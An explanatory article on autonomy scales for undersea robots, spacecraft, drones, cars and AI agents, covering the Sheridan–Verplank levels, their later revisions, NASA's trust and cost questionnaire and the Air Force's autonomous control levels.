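# Autonomy scales for robots, drones and cars, and what AI autonomy levels inherited from them

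## What an autonomy scale is and what it is used for

An autonomy scale is an ordered set of levels that describe how far a machine operates without a person. At the lowest level, a person does everything or steers the machine directly. The levels above it divide the work between person and machine, until at the highest level the machine needs nobody. The best-known scale is for cars and runs from Level 0, a car with no driving automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself in all conditions in which a human could. Long before the car scale, engineers wrote scales for undersea robots and then for military drones. Since 2023, researchers have also written them for AI systems.

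War on the Rocks, a defence publication, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. This definition is broad enough to include air bags and anti-lock brakes. Philosophers usually require more, such as acting on principles of one's own choosing, but people who grade drones do not assess that.

### Automatic and autonomous

Many engineers therefore want a narrower definition that excludes the air bag. Frost, Goebel and Celaya, in *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications*, borrow an example from Bruce Clough, who worked on the US Air Force's levels for drones. An autopilot is automatic because it carries out a plan exactly as programmed, whereas a guidance system that decides on its own actions is autonomous. If a storm lies across the planned path, the autopilot holds the heading the crew set and flies into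 it, but the guidance system compares the routes around the storm and chooses one.

Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers, turn this into a test of predictability. An automatic system applies fixed rules to a restricted set of inputs, so the same inputs always give the same output. An autonomous system may respond differently to the same inputs. Williams and Scharre acknowledge the objection that an "autonomous" process could count as a very complicated automatic one if engineers know how likely each possible output is. They reply that a truly self-governing system has to learn and adapt, so its overall behaviour may be predictable while its individual actions are not. A guidance system that picks its route by a fixed optimisation formula might well not meet this demanding requirement, and Clough's example would then contain two automatic machines.

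The dispute matters less than it seems to for someone writing a scale. Williams and Scharre themselves call the distinction "almost irrelevant" to the question of how much human control is appropriate, and Frost and colleagues treat automation as a subset of autonomy. Most scales do the same, with automatic functions on the lower levels and autonomous ones higher up. The drawback is that a step up the scale can mean either that the machine makes harder decisions or that a person is less involved in them. These changes often happen together, but not always.

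An autonomy scale can rank the ways a machine is supervised, even if the word "autonomous" has no degrees. A drone's supervisor, for example, may approve each action beforehand, hold a veto for a few seconds or read a report afterwards. Newman (2021), in *Coming to Terms*, rejects levels altogether, arguing that an actor either performs a task autonomously or works under supervision. That may be right for one task at one moment, but a drone performs many tasks, and the supervision may differ between them.

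In the control theory paper *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, Antsaklis argues that a system is autonomous only with respect to a set of goals and under a set of uncertainties, much as a solution is "optimal" only with respect to some criterion. A train that shuttles between airport terminals runs without a driver because its rails are fixed and nobody crosses them, so little varies except the flow of passengers. A car in a city has to cope with pedestrians, weather and other drivers who change lanes without warning. Both may run without a driver, but calling both "fully autonomous" would hide most of what makes the car harder to build.

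### Orders, measurements and profiles

Nearly all the well-known scales are ordinal, which means their numbers give the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Places in a race work the same way, showing who came second but not how many seconds behind. Williams and Scharre point out that on an early ten-level scale, nobody can compare the step from 1 to 2 with the step from 7 to 8, and level 6 is not twice as autonomous as level 3. An average assumes equal steps, so if a manufacturer reports that the average level of its fleet has risen from 3.2 to 3.6, the figure has no clear meaning.

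A measured scale would have equal steps, and Antsaklis proposes one. The level of autonomy, L, is a product:

L = (measure of the set of goals) × (measure of the set of uncertainties)

A system scores higher if it achieves more goals, or if it achieves the same goals when more could go wrong. Two systems can be ranked without figures if one can do everything the other can and more. For example, a cruise control that holds its speed on both steep and gentle hills ranks above one that manages only gentle hills. When neither system's abilities include the other's, the ranking depends on the scores. Suppose the train gets 4 for goals and 1 for uncertainties, and the car gets 2 and 3. Multiplying each pair gives the car 6 and the train 4, so the car ranks higher. If the car gets 1.5 for uncertainties instead, its total drops to 3 and the train ranks higher. Someone has to decide how much a pedestrian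 in the road adds to the uncertainty score, and two careful people could decide differently.

An autonomy scale can give a machine one score or several. A machine usually has more than one function, and Frost and colleagues describe a common division into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A reconnaissance drone might do the first two entirely by itself and leave the decision to an officer. A profile, which is a set of separate scores, shows that difference better than a single number.

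Profiles also have drawbacks. One NASA scheme has eight levels for each of four functions, which makes 8⁴, or 4,096, possible profiles, too many for anyone to remember or to write rules about one by one. Profiles also lack the simple ranking that makes a scale attractive. If one machine scores 6 for analysis and 2 for action, and another scores 3 and 5, neither is higher overall. To rank them, a buyer again has to decide how to weight the functions.

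### Capability and permitted autonomy

A system's capability is what it is able to do, and its permitted autonomy is what it is allowed to do without a person's involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) observes that the two often differ in human organisations, where an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval before starting it. The same can hold for an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools to carry out a request. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that does well on every test of ability but must consult its user before each action, so it has high capability and low autonomy. An agent can also have low capability and high autonomy, such as one that has only a calculator but can run unattended all day.

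In Zheng and colleagues' account, capability limits permission, since there is no point in permitting what a system cannot do. The organisation considers the risk and then chooses a level at or below that limit. They criticise earlier scales, including the one for cars, because a single series of levels often combines capability and permission. A reader who sees only "level 4" then cannot tell whether it means that the machine can act alone or that it is allowed to.

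Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, notes that a system in operation may show more or less autonomy than its designers specified, and that existing measures work only during design or testing, when the assessor knows the system's goals. Someone who encounters an unfamiliar drone in flight does not know its goals and so cannot use those measures.

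### The main scales since 1978

The scales that later writers cite most often appeared over some 45 years:

- 1978: Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked ten ways of dividing decisions between a human operator and a computer, with undersea robots in mind.
- Around 2000: The US Air Force Research Laboratory drew up autonomous control levels for unmanned aircraft, from 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle to 10 for a fully autonomous one.
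- 2003 to 2008: A working group of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS, of which Huang, Messina and Albus (2003), in *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)*, presented an early version.
- 2014: The standards body SAE International issued the first edition of J3016, the document behind the levels for cars, as *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014).
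- 2023: Morris and colleagues published autonomy levels for AI and, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, linked them to how general a system's abilities are.

### Four jobs for one scale

People use these scales for four purposes, one of which is to specify a system before it is built. According to Williams and Scharre, a key reason for creating levels was to let defence leaders and designers check whether a programme had met its goals for increasing autonomy. A designer can also pick a level for each function and then consider how that choice would affect the operator's workload and attention.

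People also use autonomy scales to compare existing systems. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory scored simple robots on how well they move, acquire energy and protect themselves. Air Force researchers found that the same chart could hold an ant, a toaster and a human being, but Frost and colleagues report that it didn't work for grading drones. The Air Force needed to distinguish one aircraft from another, and those three skills were too broad for that.

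Scales also inform users. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* lists this among the reasons for having levels, because the owner of a system may expect particular performance and functions from its level. The wording of the levels therefore matters. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the newest edition of J3016, rewords the one-line summaries of its levels to make the differences easier to understand, and warns in capital letters that the summaries are not the definitions. Giving lay readers a simpler text than engineers is sensible, but the two texts could become inconsistent.

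The last use of an autonomy scale is to set rules. In September 2026, TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reported the final text of GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory national safety standard for driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. The levels define which systems the standard covers. They cannot also supply the safety requirements, at least if they resemble the levels in J3016, which SAE International describes as a taxonomy and expressly not as a safety standard. A Level 4 car needs less from its driver than a Level 2 car, but it is not necessarily safer.

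A scale built for one of these jobs may fail at another. Williams and Scharre find that simple numbered lists give policymakers a reasonable grasp of the subject and fit easily into legal guidance, but that engineers find them too ambiguous to build from. For example, "The human may veto the action" is clear enough for a policy paper, but a programmer has to know how many seconds the human gets and what happens if no answer comes. Scales with several dimensions suit engineering trade-offs better but are harder to put into a statute or on a dashboard. Huang, Messina and colleagues write in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that measures of autonomy must "encompass many dimensions and serve many audiences". Those two demands conflict, because most audiences would like one number.

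### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who writes an autonomy scale has to answer six questions, if only by default:

1. What does the scale grade? It may be the division of decisions between a person and a machine, the things a machine can do alone, or the things it may do alone. "Autonomy" is too vague an answer.
2. For which function? In J3016 the level belongs to whichever driving feature is engaged at the time, so one car can operate at several levels in the course of a single trip.
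3. In what context? A cruise control that copes on gentle hills may not cope on a mountain pass, and a level that leaves out the road promises too much.
4. Who takes over when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was built for? At Level 3 a human has to drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4 the car has to reduce the risk without one.
5. How can anyone test it? The machine has to behave as its level implies, and the person has to be capable of the part that the level leaves over. A driver who stops watching the road while the cruise control is on still has the role of driver under J3016, "even while they are neglecting it".
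6. Who assigns the level, and on what evidence? Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work at ExxonMobil's technology company, rely on the company's own risk review. Feng and colleagues would have an outside body issue certificates.

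## Grading who decides: the Sheridan–Verplank scale

The Sheridan–Verplank scale came out of ocean engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed what engineers knew about controlling undersea vehicles remotely, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person operates from somewhere else. Sheridan and Verplank worked at the Man-Machine Systems Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The Office of Naval Research paid for Sheridan's work on supervisory control, and the US Navy's Naval Ocean Systems Center developed an arm for a free-swimming submersible as part of the same effort.

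### From steering to supervising

Around 1970, divers were still more dexterous and manoeuvrable than crewed work vehicles with arms. But smaller unmanned vehicles were catching up, divers were reaching their depth limits, and the death rate among commercial divers in the North Sea was alarming. A crewed submersible protected the people inside, but its pressure hull and life support made it much more expensive than the same vehicle without a crew. A teleoperator avoided both the danger and the expense, provided someone could control it well enough.

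Controlling undersea vehicles remotely was hard because cameras showed little in muddy water and the vehicles' arms were slow and clumsy compared with human hands. A vehicle without a cable also had to communicate by sound, which carries far less data than a wire. Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres a second, so an operator three kilometres away sees the result of a command at least four seconds after giving it. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed drawing the vehicle's predicted movement over the slow video or sonar picture. In simulations, this display gave people good control in conditions where control was otherwise practically impossible.

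Verplank's display helped a person steer. Under supervisory control, a computer takes over most of the steering and runs the machine directly while the person sets goals and watches. Sheridan's group at MIT argued that fixed automation could not do many undersea jobs because they are different each time, and that nobody in the 1970s knew how to build a robot that could do them entirely by itself. But computers were getting smaller and cheaper, so the group thought the most reliable course was to add a little computer control to the teleoperator and leave planning and higher-level decisions to a human. The group expected that better computers would make good communication between operator and machine more necessary.

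Brooks and Sheridan, in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, describe a test system called SUPERMAN, in which the operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and the machine the well-defined ones. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, the operator placed the arm on the nut and pressed a button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, moved back and turned again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and returned control to the operator. The operator could take over at any time by pulling the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

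*Human control of AI systems* lists five steps in a supervisor's work: planning the task, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring the work, intervening when the task is finished or goes wrong, and learning from the result. It includes steering only as one form of intervention.

### The ten levels

Supervisory control leaves open how much of each decision the computer should make. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels, from nearly all human to all computer. The list below follows the later, better-known version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Suppose a pipeline on the seabed is leaking. A manipulator (a mechanical arm) can close any of several valves, and an operator on a ship is responsible for the repair.

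1. The computer gives no help. The operator picks a valve and guides the arm through every movement.
2. The computer lists every valve that the arm could close.
3. The computer cuts the list to the two or three best candidates.
4. The computer recommends one valve, and the operator is free to ignore the recommendation.
5. The computer recommends one valve and closes it if the operator approves.
6. The computer announces that it will close a valve in, say, 30 seconds, and does so unless the operator objects.
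7. The computer closes a valve and then always reports what it has done.
8. The computer closes a valve and reports only if the operator asks.
9. The computer closes a valve and reports only if it decides that the operator should know.
10. The computer makes every decision, closes whichever valve it selects and ignores the operator.

The biggest change for the operator comes between levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they are away, the valve stays open at level 5 but closes at level 6. From level 7 upwards, nobody on the ship can approve or veto the action before the valve moves.

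### The wording of 1978 and the wording of 2000

The original scale differs from the familiar one at both ends. At level 1 of the 1978 scale, as Designing Buildings reproduces it, the human does the task and then turns it over to the computer to implement. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels in the same way. This suits undersea work, where an operator on a ship cannot turn a valve by hand, so a machine has to carry out even the decisions a human makes alone. The later level 1, with no computer assistance, fits a much wider range of work.

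The difference at level 10 is more serious. In *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, which adapts the 1978 scale, the computer at this level selects and executes the task and decides whether to tell the human. In the original, it also decides whether to do the job at all, which separates level 10 from level 9. In the 2000 version, the computer instead acts autonomously, "ignoring the human".

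Those words could describe two quite different manipulators. A level 10 manipulator under the 1978 wording might report every valve it closes, since it may decide each time that the operator should know. The 1978 wording also doesn't specify what it does if the operator orders it to stop. A manipulator that ignores the human would keep working despite the order. A safety officer might accept the first manipulator for a remote pipeline but reject the second for any site.

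The harsher wording predates 2000. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) reprints a scale from Sheridan's 1992 book on telerobotics that ends with the computer "ignoring the human". Later writers often attribute this wording to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), for example, presents the 2000 version as the Sheridan–Verplank levels. Anyone who adopts level 10 in a rule or a contract should therefore quote its wording rather than rely on the number.

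Level 6 changed too. In the 1978 version, the computer informs the human in plenty of time to stop the action, while in the later version it allows a restricted time for a veto. Neither version gives a number of seconds, but to allow "plenty" of time a designer must at least consider how long an operator needs, whereas a "restricted" time could be too short for anyone to use.

### Several changes on one ladder

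The scale uses a single number, from 1 to 10, to cover at least four things that change between levels: who produces the options, who chooses among them, whether the person can stop the action, and what the person learns about it.

| Level | Who produces the options | Who chooses | How the person can stop the action | What the computer reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Person | By not acting | Nothing |
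| 2 | Computer, all of them | Person | By not acting | Not specified |
| 3 | Computer, a few | Person | By not acting | Not specified |
| 4 | Computer, one | Person | By not acting | Not specified |
| 5 | Computer, one | Computer, if the person agrees | By withholding approval | Not specified |
| 6 | Computer | Computer, unless the person objects | By a veto in time | Not specified |
| 7 | Computer | Computer | Not possible | Always what it did |
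| 8 | Computer | Computer | Not possible | What it did, on request |
| 9 | Computer | Computer | Not possible | What it decides to report |
| 10 | Computer | Computer | Not possible | Nothing |

Each column changes in a different part of the scale. Levels 2 to 4 concern the options, levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and levels 7 to 9 concern reports. Proud and colleagues divided the scale similarly, reading levels 2 to 4 as being about who makes the decision and levels 5 to 9 as being about how to execute it, with levels 1 and 10 as the limits of both. In the later version, a fifth element, the physical work, also passes from person to computer between levels 4 and 5.

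Because the changes come in a fixed order, the scale leaves out some ordinary arrangements. An operator might name three valves that are safe to close and let the computer pick whichever the arm can reach soonest. The person produces the options and the computer chooses, which is the reverse of level 4. A designer might also let the arm act at once but give the operator a minute to reopen the valve. This gives the computer more freedom than level 6, since the arm acts first, but leaves the operator more power than level 7.

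The scale also has only one dimension, so, as *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* objects, it can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. Someone operating a highly automated robot arm with a good stop button may have a lot of automation and a lot of control.

### Do levels 7 to 9 differ in autonomy?

At levels 7, 8 and 9, the computer closes the valve at the same moment, without asking. At level 7 the operator on the ship then gets a report, at level 8 the operator has to ask for one, and at level 9 the operator may or may not get one. For a single action that nobody can undo, the three levels have the same autonomy and differ only in reporting.

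Most work consists of more than one action, though, so a report that comes too late to change one action can still help the operator influence later ones. An operator who learns that the arm has closed the wrong valve can have it reopened and correct the program before the next leak. Over a day's work, a level 7 arm is therefore easier to supervise than a level 9 arm, and in that sense less independent.

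Even then, the order of levels 8 and 9 is doubtful. Level 9 gives the computer more control over the information, but the operator does not necessarily receive less of it. An operator at level 8 who does not know that the valve has moved has no reason to ask about it, and may learn nothing all day. A level 9 computer might keep its operator well informed by reporting every change in pressure above a low threshold.

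Some people who use the scale have dropped these distinctions. PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, written for the oil and gas industry, gives a revised version with eight levels. At level 7 the system chooses an action, performs it and informs the human, and at the next level it does everything autonomously. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers software that shares data analysis between a person and a computer. It found only five of the ten levels in use, the highest being a system that acts and then informs the human. This is weak evidence about machines in general, because designers of software for joint work with an analyst have little reason to make it hide what it does. But it shows that a reviewer can sort a whole field without levels 8 and 9 of the original scale.

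A designer could replace the three levels with one level for acting without consent and a separate statement of what the operator is told, when, and by whose choice. That statement would also be useful at the lower levels, where the scale doesn't cover reports, because an operator who approves closing a valve still needs to know whether it closed.

### Four functions instead of one

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. In the same year, he helped to write the best-known revision. Parasuraman and colleagues use the same four functions that Frost and colleagues describe, and let designers automate each to a different degree:

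- Information acquisition means sensing and recording. The manipulator's cameras, sonar and pressure gauges do this at the leaking pipeline.
- Information analysis means working out what the data imply, for example where the leak is and how quickly pressure will fall.
- Decision and action selection means choosing what to do, such as which valve to close.
- Action implementation means doing it, which here means moving the arm and turning the valve.

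The four functions follow a simple model of how people process information, from sensing through understanding and deciding to responding. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels describe decisions and actions, and *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* uses them to grade those two stages in farm robots. Levels for sensing and analysis need separate definitions, because a step such as approving a suggestion applies to choosing a valve but not to a gauge taking a reading.

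Suppose a designer has written such definitions and scores each function from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automatic). The manipulator's sensors search the pipeline and filter the readings with little help, so acquisition gets 8. The computer locates the leak, but the operator can inspect and correct the result, so analysis gets 6. The computer then recommends a valve and leaves the choice to the operator, so decision gets 4. After the operator has chosen, the arm closes the valve by itself and reports, so action gets 7 and the full profile is 8–6–4–7.

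A simpler manipulator might have the profile 2–2–4–7. Its operator watches raw video, reads the gauges and works out the position of the leak on a chart. The computer then recommends the nearest valve upstream and closes it once the operator approves. Both machines are at level 5 on the original ladder, because both recommend one action and perform it with the operator's consent. But the second operator does far more before the recommendation appears, and is probably better placed to notice if it is wrong. The first operator may have only the computer's own analysis to judge the recommendation by.

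That weakness is easy to miss even in the profile. A computer that selects and interprets the data can largely determine the decision, even when a low score for that stage suggests that the person is in charge. If its analysis puts the leak in the wrong section of pipe, every valve on its list may be wrong. The four scores show where to look for this problem, but a designer has to read them together because they are not independent.

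### Choosing a level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues also give an iterative procedure for setting the levels, in which a designer can change an earlier choice when a later step shows a problem.

1. Ask what the system should automate, and sort the work into the four functions.
2. Choose a provisional level for each function.
3. Examine what those levels would do to the person's performance. These are the primary criteria: mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next), excessive trust in the automation and loss of skill.
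4. Adjust the levels and apply the secondary criteria, which include the reliability of the automation and the cost of a wrong decision or action.
5. Settle on a level for each function, or go back to an earlier step.

The method considers the operator first because automation changes the work people do and does not simply replace it. This order is unusual in engineering, where a typical project might first ask whether the computer works and how much it costs. Whether intermediate levels help operators has to be tested in experiments.

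At the pipeline, a designer might begin with a high level for all four functions. Under the primary criteria, acquisition could probably stay at a high level, since nobody benefits from reading twenty gauges by eye. A high level is more doubtful for the decision, because an operator who has not chosen a valve for six months may have forgotten how, and may not notice that the computer is about to choose badly. The designer therefore lowers the decision to level 4 or 5. Applying the secondary criteria, the designer then considers how often the leak detector is wrong and what happens if the arm closes the wrong valve. The designer might raise the level again if a mistake would only interrupt the flow for an hour, but should keep the lower level if it could burst the pipe.

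PetroWiki notes that designers can also let the level change during operation to suit the demands of the work. The arm might wait for approval on a quiet day but close valves immediately during a major spill. The operator then has to know at every moment which level applies.

The paper's abstract describes the model as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. The procedure gives designers the same questions in the same order, which should make their reasoning easier to check. But it has no formula for trading workload against reliability, so two teams could answer every question honestly and choose different levels. Sheridan later became more cautious. In a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he argued that making a science of dividing work between humans and automation "may be an unachievable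 objective".

### NASA's method for spacecraft

Three years after the 2000 revision, Proud and colleagues at NASA's Johnson Space Center tried to quantify how autonomous a system should be. During the Apollo programme, NASA had left most decisions to flight controllers on the ground because onboard computers were slow and short of memory. It kept much of that arrangement for the Space Shuttle, partly to save money. For the Shuttle's planned successor, the team was developing a prototype flight manager called SMART, which could monitor a flight, revise the plan and send commands. They looked for a way to decide how autonomous SMART should be, but found mostly tests of how intelligent a finished machine was. Much of the literature also assumed that complete autonomy was the goal.

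The team took its four functions from the military strategist John Boyd, whose cycle is observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These correspond closely to the four functions proposed in 2000. Each has its own eight levels, which gives 4,096 possible profiles. Writing a separate scale for each function removed the need to grade a gauge by whether it requests approval. The levels for observing describe how the computer gathers, filters and displays data, and those for acting describe who carries out the choice.

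The levels for acting resemble those on Sheridan's ladder. At level 3 the computer acts after a human approves. Levels 4 and 5 give the human a limited time to veto the action. That time is fixed in advance at level 4 and depends on the situation at level 5. At level 6 the computer acts, informs the human and accepts an override afterwards. Level 7 keeps the override, but the computer informs the human only if the context requires it. Level 8 allows no human interaction. The scale thus allows an action to be reversed, which Sheridan's ladder does not. However, it still combines what the computer reports with how much control the human has, and so do the upper levels for deciding. The computer ranks the options at every level from 5 to 8, and these levels differ in how much of the result and of its reasons the human sees.

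To choose a level, designers, programmers and operators answer 35 questions about each function, most of them on a five-point scale. The first version combined all the answers into one score. The team came to see this as a major flaw, because people may refuse to trust a system that would be cheap and useful, or trust one that would be too expensive to build. They split the questionnaire into two parts:

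- The trust limit is the highest level at which people would trust the function. The questions ask how likely an unforeseen situation is, whether a human could tell when to override the computer, and how familiar its output would look. One existing tool had reduced a landing site's suitability to a single number relative to 1, and its users never came to trust it.
- The cost/benefit limit is the level that gives the best return for the effort. The questions ask how much time is available to act, how many lines of code the function needs and how boring the job would be for a person.

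Some questions count a "high" answer towards more autonomy and others count it towards less, which makes it harder to steer the result. The team then takes the lower of two limits, one set by trust and the other by cost and benefit. NASA can build to that level. Alternatively, it can try to raise trust through tests and training if trust set the limit, or look for a cheaper design if cost and benefit did.

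The sample results cover 137 functions of a planned vehicle called the Orbital Space Plane. Four of them concern a pad abort, an emergency escape before the vehicle has left the launch pad:

| Function | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Level to design for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: monitor for an emergency | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Orient: evaluate the situation | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide: choose whether to abort | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
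| Act: carry out the abort | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

The profile is therefore about 4–6–6–7. At level 4 for observing, the computer gathers and displays all the information and highlights what is relevant. At level 6 for deciding, it ranks the options and shows the human a reduced list with reasons. At level 7 for acting, it carries out the abort, informs the human only if the context requires it and accepts an override afterwards. Trust sets the limit for the first three functions, and cost and benefit set it for the last. The gap between the two limits is widest for observing, where cost and benefit would justify level 7 but trust only allows level 4. If the team wants more autonomy in a pad abort, observing is the function where it should start building trust.

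These figures are less exact than they look, because the team had not yet calibrated the scoring. An output of 5 did not necessarily match level 5 on the scale, so rounding to a level, as above, only illustrates the method. Proud and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare functions and see which lean towards more autonomy. Even these comparisons need care, because 29 of the 30 observing functions in the sample have a trust limit of exactly 4.00. Separate judgements about propellant, flight rules and sensors are unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so a cap in the scoring probably produced the figure.

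The team also reports that deciding functions tend to be the least autonomous in each phase of flight, but the printed scores for observing are on average lower than those for deciding, both before launch and during ascent. The claim could still be right, because a 4 for observing does not represent the same amount of autonomy as a 4 for deciding, but the scores alone are not enough to establish it. The finding that functions score higher during ascent than in orbit is better supported. Proud and colleagues had expected this, since ascent leaves little time for people to act. However, the questionnaire includes a question about how much time is available, and answering "little" raises the score, so the agreement mainly shows that the tool reflects its designers' assumptions.

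## Grading what an aircraft can do alone: autonomous control levels

NASA's questionnaire helped engineers decide how autonomous a future spacecraft should be, while the US Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to know whether the unmanned aircraft it was helping to develop were becoming more autonomous. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap* (2002), a Pentagon initiative on fixed-wing aircraft needed a measure of autonomy in 2000, and the autonomous control levels were created to meet that need.

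Bruce Clough explained the laboratory's thinking in a 2002 paper, *Metrics, Schmetrics!* He wanted a measure that senior managers could understand from a couple of briefing slides, that covered past and future aircraft, and that had enough steps to show what a research programme had achieved. The Draper Laboratory already had a scale with three separate measures. *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that this scale was too coarse for groups of aircraft, which reached the top of it.

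### The roadmap's ten levels

In the Vietnam War, operators flew most drones by hand, from the aircraft that launched them or from the ground. The D-21, a drone launched from a spy plane, flew a programmed mission and brought back film. In 1988 Boeing's Condor flew from take-off to landing without anyone at a control stick, and it could switch to backup equipment or divert to another runway.

The Sheridan–Verplank scale is little help in ranking these machines. A D-21 in flight asked nobody for approval, which would put it near the top, yet all it could do was follow its program. The autonomous control levels rank aircraft by what they can do. The 2002 roadmap has only a short label for each level, such as "distributed control" for level 8. Spelled out, they are roughly these:

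1. A person guides the aircraft remotely.
2. The aircraft monitors and diagnoses its own condition during flight.
3. It adapts to failures and to changing flight conditions.
4. It replans its route on board.
5. Several aircraft coordinate as a group.
6. The group revises its tactical plan.
7. The group pursues tactical goals.
8. The aircraft share control of the group among themselves.
9. The group pursues strategic goals.
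10. Swarms operate with full autonomy.

### Clough's four columns

Clough's version has a chart with four columns: observe, orient, decide and act. These are the stages of John Boyd's cycle, which NASA's team also used. The lower levels of the chart, in simplified wording, are:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uses mission data loaded before take-off and basic flight sensors | Tests itself before and after the flight | Follows programmed mission and abort plans | Needs miles of separation from other aircraft |
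| 2 | Senses its own condition | Detects that it has a problem | Switches to another stored or uploaded plan | Carries out an assigned plan alone |
| 3 | Adds a history and models of its condition | Judges how bad the problem is and adjusts its controls | Compares its condition with the needs of the mission and goes home if it falls short | Same as level 2 |
| 4 | Adds data from friendly aircraft | Works out what the problem means for the whole flight | Replans its route on board after an event | Can also fly within hundreds of yards of others |
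| 5 | Detects other aircraft with its own sensors | Predicts failures and helps manage the group's resources | Replans for predicted conditions and avoids collisions | Carries out an assigned plan as part of a group |

Above level 5, people's orders become less specific. They give the group of aircraft a tactical goal at levels 6 and 7 and a strategic goal at levels 8 and 9. Clough's example of a level 8 order is to hunt for Scud missiles. The aircraft also have to understand more about the enemy, from its location at level 6 to its strategy at level 9.

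Clough's chart starts at 0 for remotely piloted aircraft, whereas the roadmap puts remote guidance at level 1. Clough's level 1, flying a preplanned mission, has no counterpart in the roadmap, so the D-21 falls somewhere between the roadmap's first two levels. The roadmap's top level is a swarm, while Clough's is an aircraft capable of total independence that coordinates with others when necessary. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) adds to the confusion by describing Clough's chart as reaching full autonomy at level 9. A contract that demands "level 9" should therefore name the version.

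The 2002 roadmap also contains a second set of levels, which grades how much control an operator has through a common ground station. Higher levels mean more operator control rather than more aircraft autonomy. At level 1 the operator only receives images second-hand, and at level 5 the operator controls the aircraft from take-off to landing.

### An aircraft that replans after an engine fault

Suppose a twin-engined survey drone follows a fixed route over mountains. One engine fails, and the other can't hold enough height to clear the next ridge. The drone calculates a new route through a valley to an airfield. Its scores on Clough's chart might be:

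- Observe: 2. The drone has sensors on its engines, but no history or models of their condition, and it receives no data from other aircraft.
- Orient: 3. It estimates how much thrust remains and adjusts its controls to fly on one engine.
- Decide: 4. It works out a new route on board in response to an event.
- Act: 3. It completes the flight alone but can't fly close to other aircraft. The entries for levels 2 and 3 are identical, so it meets both.

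The profile is 2–3–4–3. The drone is at level 4 if the highest column sets the overall level, but at level 2 if the lowest does, the same as an aircraft that can only switch between stored plans. The average is 3, which means little on an ordinal scale. The roadmap's list places the drone directly at level 4, under "onboard route replan".

A cautious buyer would probably go by the lowest score, because a good planner is of little use if poor sensors give it bad data. But a research manager who had just paid for the planner would see no progress under that rule. The same disagreement arose over NASA's separate scales. Notes from a NIST workshop record that managers wanted to be able to say "my vehicle is a 5", while developers resisted merging the scores.

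The columns are also hard to separate because the four stages can overlap, as *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* (2026) points out. Software that detects a drop in thrust and infers an engine failure might belong under observing or orienting, so two assessors could score it differently.

A successful flight to the airfield doesn't prove level 4 either. Engineers might have stored the valley route in advance, which would put the drone's decision at level 2. Many drones have such scripted responses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that some remotely piloted aircraft, when they lose contact with their operators, fly a triangular pattern until fuel runs low and then return to base. A tester would have to create a fault for which nobody had stored a response to tell replanning from a script.

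### Where the roadmaps placed real aircraft

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Roadmap 2000-2025* (2001) put Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, between levels 2 and 3. The 2002 roadmap gave it the same grade and plotted two older drones, Predator and Pioneer, lower. Global Hawk could isolate and compensate for a wide range of failures, but it did so by following decision trees written in advance. Its designers had to consider each failure in each part of the mission, since losing a flight computer during the take-off run calls for a different response from losing one at cruising altitude.

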